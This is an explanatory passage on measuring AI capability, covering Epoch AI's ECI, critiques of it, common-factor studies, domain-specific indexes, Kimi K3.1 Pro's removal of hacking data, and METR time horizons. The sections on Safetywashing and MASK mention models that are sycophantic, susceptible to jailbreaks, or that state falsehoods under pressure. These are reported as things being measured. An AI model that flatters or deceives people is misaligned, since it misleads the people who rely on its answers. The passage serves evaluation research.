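The Rosetta Stone paper used least squares, which finds the single set of values that brings predicted scores closest to actual ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which finds many plausible sets. It assumes almost nothing at the start about where a model or benchmark belongs on the scale. A sampling program draws thousands of sets, each with a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Sets that fit the observed scores well are drawn more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

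The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so any steady rise in capability over time is a result, not an assumption of the method. The fit includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling give little information about its position on the scale.

Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. The standard deviation around an expected score *μ* is 2*σ*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)), where *σ* is the benchmark's noise at 50%. If *σ* is 10 percentage points, a model with an expected score of 50% would typically score within 10 points of that, and a model with an expected score of 90% within 6. A surprising result on a noisy benchmark therefore moves the index less than the same result on a less noisy one.

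If the assumptions behind the fit are right, a model's capability has a 90% probability of lying inside its interval. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape, that describing a model takes more than one number, or that poor elicitation lowered the model's scores.

The interval also describes a model's position relative to the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates intervals by refitting the index to resampled datasets. After each refit, it shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Their scores therefore show no uncertainty, and any uncertainty about their capability appears in the other models' intervals, growing with distance from the anchors. In data from September 2026, using 500 resampled datasets, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, with an interval of 148.6 to 150.8, and Claude Fable 5 scored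 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.0 to 164.9, nearly matched Claude Fable 5's, and their scores were less than a point apart, so the data didn't show which was better. But overlap alone is not a reliable test, because two models far above the anchors share much of their uncertainty. An error in how far the scale is stretched moves both scores in the same direction. Counting how often one model is ahead of the other across the individual draws is a better check.

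### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (November 2025), researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind examined whether a single number per model could be useful, while acknowledging that one number can't capture everything a model can do. The resulting ranking broadly matched users' ratings of the models. The fit explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit had already used those scores, so this is an easier test than predicting new ones.

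Estimates for new benchmarks were less reliable. When almost every model fails a benchmark, all the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and the researchers think their method then overstates the difficulty. It is therefore premature to claim that a new test is far beyond current models until a few models have begun to solve it.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. A straight-line forecast from the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because that was when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for the leading models without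 reasoning.

The paper's other applications gave weaker results. The researchers combined the capability estimates with data on training and calculated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But that figure is based on three families of Llama models, and the plausible range ran from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

They also tested whether the index could give early warning of a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data where progress doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. In simulations without any acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so an alarm would justify little more than looking for other evidence. In the real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their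 threshold.

### Averaging scores or rating tasks

A simpler method is to take a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of tests. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, is a composite of 10 tests, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An average needs no assumption about curves, and anyone with the scores and weights can check it. It may also lose very little information, since Lewis notes that when every model takes every question, the number of correct answers typically correlates above 0.9 with the ability that item response theory estimates. The ECI's more elaborate method is useful mainly when many scores are missing.

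Average benchmark scores can only be compared between models that have taken all the same tests. Tests have to be replaced as models saturate them, so averages stop being comparable when a comparison spans several years. Testing conditions also affect averages. For example, Claude Fable 5 can hand requests that trigger its safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and did so on about 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested it. A score that includes those answers partly measures the older model's performance.

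The two indexes can also rank different models first. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 61 points. The ECI data from September put it 0.9 points behind Claude Fable 5, but a gap that small is no reason to think either index is wrong.

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) rates every task on 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand for one ability or kind of knowledge, such as attention, quantitative reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Its developers then observe how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives the model a profile of 18 levels, one per rubric. They predict whether the model will solve a new task by comparing this profile with the task's demands.

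The ADeLe Team argues that rating tasks with a rubric avoids a weakness of any index built by comparing models with each other. If every model in a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability doesn't help explain differences in their scores, and statistical analysis won't detect it. The results then depend on which models and tests the researchers included. One earlier study of language models found three underlying abilities, another found one and an analysis by Epoch AI found two. The team considers the ECI's scale unstable for the same reason. A task's rubric rating stays the same when new models come out.

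The team tested its predictions on 15 models, using kinds of tasks that the predictor had not seen. Given one task that a model solved and one that it failed, the predictor gave the solved task the higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful evidence that the profiles carry over to new tasks, which is necessary for using test results to support claims about real use. However, the strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1 from 2024, and the team says the first version needs updating for today's models and agents. Unlike the ECI, the method also requires results on individual tasks. Fixed rubrics don't guarantee equal steps between levels either, because people decided how far apart the levels should be.

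### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this by comparing the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because testers fit the scores to a bell curve. The ECI's spacing similarly depends on a logistic curve, so a gain near the top of a benchmark counts for more than an equal gain in the middle.

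Other curves would give different steps, and they fit the scores about equally well. The Rosetta Stone paper also tests a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, so a ten-point gain counts the same everywhere in between. Lewis reports that the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%. He doesn't think the choice matters much for the broad picture, because the order of the models and the general upward trend would remain. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values.

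His more serious objection is that the fit requires every benchmark to follow the same shape of curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to capability in the same way. Without that assumption, the fit can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are.

An increase of five ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML but by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI. A point would change the odds equally on every benchmark only if all the slopes were equal. Even then, the index would measure success on benchmark questions, and how that relates to wider capability would remain open.

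The dispute matters most for claims that progress has accelerated. The speed-up in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which especially suit those models. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the index began to measure a different mix of skills that year, some of the acceleration could come from the tests rather than the models. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the slopes would also be steeper if the new benchmarks were simply more precise and the fit had handled them correctly. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in three other measures and found it in time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. Lewis suspects that the first two have the same flaw as the index.

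Epoch AI itself says that a linear ECI doesn't make other things people care about linear in ECI points. That leaves little support for the claim that equal steps on the scale are equally impressive, and people's impressions don't support it either. In the Rosetta Stone fit, GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 may have been double GPT-4's gain over GPT-3, but many people found the later jump less impressive. The researchers suggested that the many releases in between had made it feel smaller, or that sparse data had distorted the older estimates. Lewis thinks the step sizes were only ever a product of the assumptions.

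One way to avoid the problem is to translate ECI values back into benchmark scores. In an early version of the data, which Epoch AI used to explain the index, GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 and scored 87% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 25% on FrontierMath. Kimi K2, at about 135, scored 33% and 2%. These comparisons don't depend on the scale having equal steps, because stretching part of it and adjusting the curves to match would leave the scores unchanged. They also show what kind of work a 15-point gap affects.

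### Problems with the scores that go in

Because developers can choose which results to publish, an index built only from their reports would tend to overstate their models' capabilities. Epoch AI counters this by running some benchmarks itself and collecting others from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. Of the current 59 benchmarks, 13 are its own evaluations, 32 come from outside leaderboards and 14 rely on developers' reports. All but one of those 14 date from 2022 or earlier, so selective reporting should distort the estimates for older models more than for current ones.

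Epoch AI has no comparable remedy for training aimed at benchmarks. It acknowledges that such training can make the index overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download) do it more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the best closed ones. If all developers did it to the same extent, the ranking would look normal but the overall trend would be too steep. Comparing results on old benchmarks with results on new, unpublished ones is a better way to detect this training than anything in the index.

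Past values also change, because each new result is added to a fit that estimates all the values together. Epoch AI says the shifts may be slight. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, the scores were 162.5 and 161.7. Changes in method can have larger effects. The score for OpenAI's o3 was about 144 in the early data, which rated each reasoning setting separately, and 147 in September 2026, after Epoch AI had begun combining the settings.

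Mixing values from different dates can create false ties. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 was 1.4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol's September value of 161.1 looks level with Claude Fable 5's value from June. It is safer to take all values from one release of the index and record its date. Values from a separately fitted index, such as the internal version that Anthropic computes partly from its own benchmarks, shouldn't be included in the same comparison.

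A model built for one field can also get a low ECI even if it is very good in that field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, scores 95.6, about the same as LLaMA-7B, a general model from the same year that is about a fifth of its size. Epoch AI acknowledges this limitation and publishes separate ECIs for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A specialized biology or hacking model could therefore be dangerous despite a low general score.

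## Separating domain skill from general capability

A model's virology score is informative about virology in particular only if it differs from the score expected from the model's general capability. A tester can estimate general capability from other tests, use it to predict the virology score, and compare the prediction error with how far models' scores usually fall from their predictions. The capability estimate should exclude virology scores, because otherwise the prediction would partly depend on the result it is meant to predict.

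Suppose models with a general ECI of 155 average 60% on the test, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that scores 74% is 1.75 standard deviations above the average, and about one model in 25 would score at least that high by chance. The score would be reasonable evidence of special skill if the tester had set out to study that one model, but weak evidence if the tester had looked through 30 models and picked the most surprising one.

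### Evidence for a common factor

A domain score can add less information when skills in different domains are closely correlated, as they are in published results. Epoch AI compared how its benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

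The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 looks small, but it may contain most of the information about separate skills. Suppose that every benchmark correlates at 0.8 with general capability. General capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between any two benchmarks. The partial correlation measures what remains between benchmarks A and B after accounting for general capability G:

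partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

With these numbers, it is 0.42 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.11 for two from different categories.

Principal component analysis is another way to look for a common factor. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in the data behind the ECI. This component looks like general capability because its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, even though the benchmarks range from science questions to computer-aided design.

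The second component gives high weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized this pattern as "Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was barely larger than components found in random data of the same shape, and the remaining components were consistent with noise. The evidence for "Claudiness" is therefore tentative, although it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

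The share of variation that the first component explains mostly reflects the average correlation between benchmarks. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. When *r* is 0.5, the share is 60% for five benchmarks and 51% for fifty. Studies with fewer benchmarks therefore tend to find a larger share, so shares from different studies are only roughly comparable.

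Earlier, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues used factor analysis, a related method that separates variation shared between tests from variation specific to each one. They found three correlated factors in the results of 29 models, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The statistical fit was below the usual standard, as they expected with so few models.

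Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), analyzed 591 models and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation in their test scores. The general factor in human intelligence tests typically explains 40% to 50%. One possible reason for the difference is that people get tired or lose concentration, which adds noise to their scores. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because true general intelligence should also show up on tests of spatial ability.

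Later studies disagree even more about the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight across 60 models and 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They kept enough factors to cover 85% of the variation and do not claim that eight is the correct number. A general factor and several narrower ones can also coexist, so these results conflict less than they appear to.

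### How correlations mislead

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if the benchmarks test different skills, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. The models with METR time horizons in Epoch AI's data range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart differ on almost everything, so nearly any two benchmarks would rank them the same way. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

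One remedy is to compare each model with others from about the same date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models and five benchmarks by subtracting the trend over time from every score. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Time therefore explains part of the common factor, but most of it remains in this small sample.

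Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when its share on four benchmarks fell to 64%, though that figure comes from only four models. After removing the common factor from the five-benchmark data, he found mostly negative correlations, averaging −0.24, and concluded that specialized skills lie beneath it. But subtracting a nearly equal-weighted average from five scores makes the remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average, even if the models have no special skills. The pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions, and grade-school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

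Model size can have the same effect as release date. Kearns analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after accounting for the number of parameters. In a standard factor analysis, a general factor explained 72% of the shared variation and was correlated with model size, so Kearns regards it as a stand-in for size. When he included size in the analysis and used an S-shaped relation between skill and score, the general factor split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

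His own results give a reason to doubt that explanation. The S-shaped relation without model size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor may have broken up mainly because of the curve's shape, not model size. The correlation of 0.48 after adjusting for size also leaves a substantial common element, which could reflect training data quality or a more fundamental cause.

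The choice of models can reverse the correlation between two tests. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning about stories. Across 4,576 open models, the correlation was about +0.5. In a curated subset of 188 better-known models, it was −0.64, so models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other.

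Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. If larger models do better on both tests, a wide range of sizes produces a positive correlation even when, among models of similar size, those that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. However, adjusting for size lowers the correlation across all models only to +0.32 and barely changes the correlation in the subset. Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or training style also contributes. Users can expect both scores to rise when they replace a small model with a much larger one, but should probably check both when choosing between models of similar size.

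Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing harmless behavior and refusing harmful tasks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

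A domain-specific score can also measure little that is specific to its domain. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, has separate questions for 14 subjects, including biology, economics and physics. Sha and Zhao found an average correlation of 0.95 between the subjects, and 0.99 between mathematics and physics. A model's biology score therefore adds almost no information to its economics score. But the model with the best average on the leaderboard they studied ranked only 441st on MATH, so a strong average doesn't guarantee strength in every field.

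### One ability or many improved together

The common factor has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities.

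This difference matters for dangerous skills. In the deep case, a developer that improves its model at programming and chemistry homework may also make it better at virology without intending to, so a rise in its general index would be a useful warning. In the contingent case, a model could gain virology skills while its general index hardly moves, or have a high index and little skill in virology.

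Psychologists have had a similar dispute about human intelligence since 1904, when Charles Spearman explained the correlations between mental tests by a single general ability. In 1916, Thomson offered another explanation, that scores will correlate even without a general ability if each test draws on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. The same could be true of AI models, whose skills might share components such as reading instructions carefully or keeping track of intermediate results. Improvements would then spread to related tasks but not to all of them.

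Epoch AI's analysis treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training data, which they would have less reason to do if improving one skill improved all the others. But they might buy such data even if it improved other skills too, so the spending isn't conclusive evidence.

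The analysis proposes testing models on something unusual that they can't have seen in training. If the scores still follow the common factor, that favors the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models saw, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make skills look more independent than they are.

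A developer could test this more directly by training two copies of a model, adding material from one field, such as virology, to only one of them, and comparing the copies on everything else. If the extra virology training also improved programming, that would be evidence of a shared ability. If it improved only virology, the common factor would look more like a result of developers' priorities. Correlations across finished models can't separate these explanations, because developers have usually changed many things at once.

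### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the common factor to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. If they don't, a developer can raise safety scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which explained about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer behavior, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability scores. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

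| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
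| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often did not. The researchers warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures were poor predictors of the correlations they found.

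The scoring rule could make as much difference as the subject. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, had a correlation with accuracy of 0.20 under one measure and 0.96 under the Brier score. Because the Brier score also improves with accuracy, a more accurate model can score better without getting better at judging its own uncertainty.

The WMDP result is the most relevant to hazard tests. With its sign reversed, it is a correlation of 0.88 between general capability and knowledge useful for biological weapons, which is higher than the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks. The correlations for chemical and cyber knowledge were 0.81 and 0.86. A high WMDP score in 2024 was therefore mostly predictable from a model's general capability. Hazardous knowledge is still just as useful to an attacker when it comes with general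 progress.

The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, so differences in size probably strengthened these correlations. Among leading models of similar capability, hazardous knowledge may correlate less strongly with the common factor. A model might not fit the pattern at all if its developer filtered biology out of the training data.

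Later researchers tried to design tests that separate domain skill from general capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures separately whether a model knows the facts and whether it states falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. A test that combined these measures could have made larger models look more truthful when they were only better informed. Gringras and Salahshoor used *Safetywashing* as a template for their audit of outdated models in published research.

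Wang and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents. In R-Judge, one of their four benchmarks, a model decides whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly accepted correlated at only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have outscored five of the 21 models. The headline score alone therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes safe from unsafe behavior.

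They also examined whether safety scores helped predict how often a model completed customer-service tasks, after adjusting for general knowledge. None clearly did, but with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller but useful one. They also adjusted only for knowledge, as measured by MMLU and GPQA, so skill at using tools could still affect the results. Anyone who reports that a domain score adds nothing beyond general capability should therefore state how they measured capability and how large an effect they could have detected.

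### Re-estimating capability from one field

A domain-specific ECI expresses a model's performance in one field on the general scale. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the calculation keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general fit. It then discards all scores from outside the field and finds the capability that minimizes the squared differences between the predicted and actual values of the remaining scores. The cybersecurity version also uses benchmarks from outside the general index.

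Suppose a model has a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160. Its mathematics scores are what one would expect from a model at 160, but its weaker results elsewhere bring the general figure down. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.21, a typical model at 155 would score 50%. This model's expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × (160 − 155))) = 74%

On a benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, the same gap would raise the expected score only to 60%.

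The fit works in the opposite direction, estimating capability from scores. If the model scored 74% on the first benchmark and 38% on another with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, its Math ECI would be 160, because that value predicts both scores. Usually no single value predicts every score exactly, so the fit uses the one whose predictions are closest overall.

The gap between a model's domain-specific ECI and its general ECI understates how much its skill in that field differs from its other skills, because the general index already includes the field. If mathematics made up a third of the evidence behind the model's general ECI of 155, a mathematics ECI of 160 would mean that the other two-thirds averaged about 152.5. The gap between mathematics and the rest would then be about 7.5 points, rather than 5.

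Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field and calculates a 90% interval by repeatedly resampling the model's scores. With only two benchmarks, a quarter of the samples contain only the first score and another quarter contain only the second. Apart from uncertainty about the benchmarks themselves, the interval therefore runs from the estimate based on one benchmark to the estimate based on the other. If a developer trained its model specifically for both benchmarks, the two estimates could agree closely, making the interval misleadingly narrow.

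### Why these indexes can't compare rates of progress

The method produces similar increases in the Math ECI and the software engineering ECI even when models improve much faster in one field than in the other. Suppose that over 20 points of general capability, the odds of success rise ninefold on a mathematics benchmark and threefold on a programming benchmark. The general fit gives the mathematics benchmark twice the slope, 0.11 compared with 0.055, because of its faster progress. The domain-specific calculation then divides each benchmark's change in log odds by its slope, which gives 20 points in both fields.

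The documentation also describes rescaling the results to the general index's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Any special strength of either model is then hidden in its own score and shifts the other models' scores instead. This is awkward because the two anchors were at opposite ends of the Claudiness component.

These indexes are still useful for comparing models. They can show a sudden jump in one field, or a developer whose models go from below their general level in a field to above it. To compare long-term rates of progress, researchers need a unit that means the same thing in both fields, such as the time people take to do the work.

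### Claude's profile

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) applied the method to Anthropic's models. Most generations of Claude were above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics. Recent models still had the lead in software engineering, but the gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECI. One point changes an expected score of 50% by only about five percentage points, even on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21.

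The repetition across generations is more convincing than any single gap, because noise would not keep producing gaps that favor the same field. This pattern supports the earlier finding of Claudiness, but not independently, because both analyses use many of the same benchmark results. A Math ECI below the general ECI means that Claude was weaker at mathematics than other AI models of similar overall capability. A person could still find Claude far better at mathematics than at ordinary office work.

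### Four axes and human baselines

A single scale works especially badly when it includes people as well as models, because one number per test-taker cannot rank people above models on one test and below them on another. Most people get nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

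A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, and each benchmark four weights that determine how much each ability counts. For a benchmark on which guessing earns a score of *g*, the formula is

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ − *d*)))

where the *a*'s are the abilities, the *w*'s are the weights and *d* is the difficulty. The abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

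The four axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. On the puzzle axis, leading models have probably passed average people but are still behind experts. On the science axis, they have ranked above every human group since 2023. On WMDP's biology questions, for example, the best model scored 88% and domain experts scored 61%. This early lead suggests that the science tests mostly reward knowing many facts across a field, so high scores on them are weak evidence that models do science better than scientists.

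WMDP's biology and chemistry questions are among the benchmarks that best define the science axis, along with ordinary science questions and hard mathematics. Hazardous biological knowledge did not form its own axis, which is consistent with the correlations in *Safetywashing*. However, with only four axes, a narrow skill is unlikely to appear separately.

The four-axis version predicts missing scores better than a single scale, but its axes depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that new versions of a model tend to improve. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently, mainly on agent tasks. Nobody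 has tested the leading models on the benchmarks that best define the question-answering axis, so the human lead on that axis is only over older models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and deliberate separation

Developers can also try to separate a skill from general capability. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to make public. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, so Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

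The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain over the previous model. On a log-odds scale, which allows for the flattening of scores near 100%, it reversed about a quarter. The loss would equal about 4 ECI points if the test had a slope of 0.21, and about 10 if the slope were 0.08. Someone who predicted the model's hacking score from its general capability would therefore have guessed too high, but would have correctly expected it to be much better at hacking than its predecessor.

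*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Most of the improvement in hacking may therefore have come from general training in programming and problem-solving, which would favor the deep explanation or at least a large overlap between skills. The filter may also have missed some of the relevant material. Still, the drop to 81% shows that part of the skill depended on specific data.

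Removing the cyberattack material cleanly separates hacking skill from general capability only if the model's other skills remain intact. Moonshot's launch post reports gains on many other benchmarks, but gains over the previous model don't show how the removal affected those skills. That would require comparing versions with and without the material on the same general tests. The reduction in hacking skill may also be reversible, because people who download the weights can train the model further on hacking material. Testing only the released version could therefore underestimate how much the model could help an attacker.

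## Converting a capability index into task length

An ECI value of 160 is hard to interpret on its own, so people often convert it into a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled human. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it noted that the index predicted METR's time horizons well, and the rule of thumb was that the horizon doubles about every 5 points. The converted figure is a best guess, and checking it requires measuring the model's time horizon directly.

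### How METR estimates a time horizon

To time each task, METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If METR has no usable human time, an expert estimates one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a few seconds to 30 hours.

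Each model then attempts every task several times, and every attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × ln(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the expected success rate is 50%. The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates:

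80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and *β* is about 0.6. Doubling a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.5, and the expected success rate is 60% on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works by itself. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The person is also assumed to be new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code could finish much sooner. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

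Handing over all work that takes less than 12 hours would also be a mistake. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, according to a METR note by one of the original time horizon paper's main authors. METR can't estimate horizons at such high success rates, because a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no scoring errors.

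### How precise the hours are

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note leaves open whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a task suite that suits one model tends to suit the others too.

The choice of tasks is probably the largest source of uncertainty. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Human completion times are another weak point, especially for long tasks. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only five of them.

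In a March analysis of the effect of these choices, METR (2026) found that about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true task length. Estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes horizons too low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting these attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

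The curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR edited the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can only fit those failures by being shallow. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, a shallow curve reaches 50% at too long a task length.

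Until March 3, 2026, a mistake in METR's software made this worse by penalizing steep slopes, which made all the curves a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Working the rule of thumb

If a horizon doubles every 5 ECI points, the conversion is

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(ECI difference / 5)

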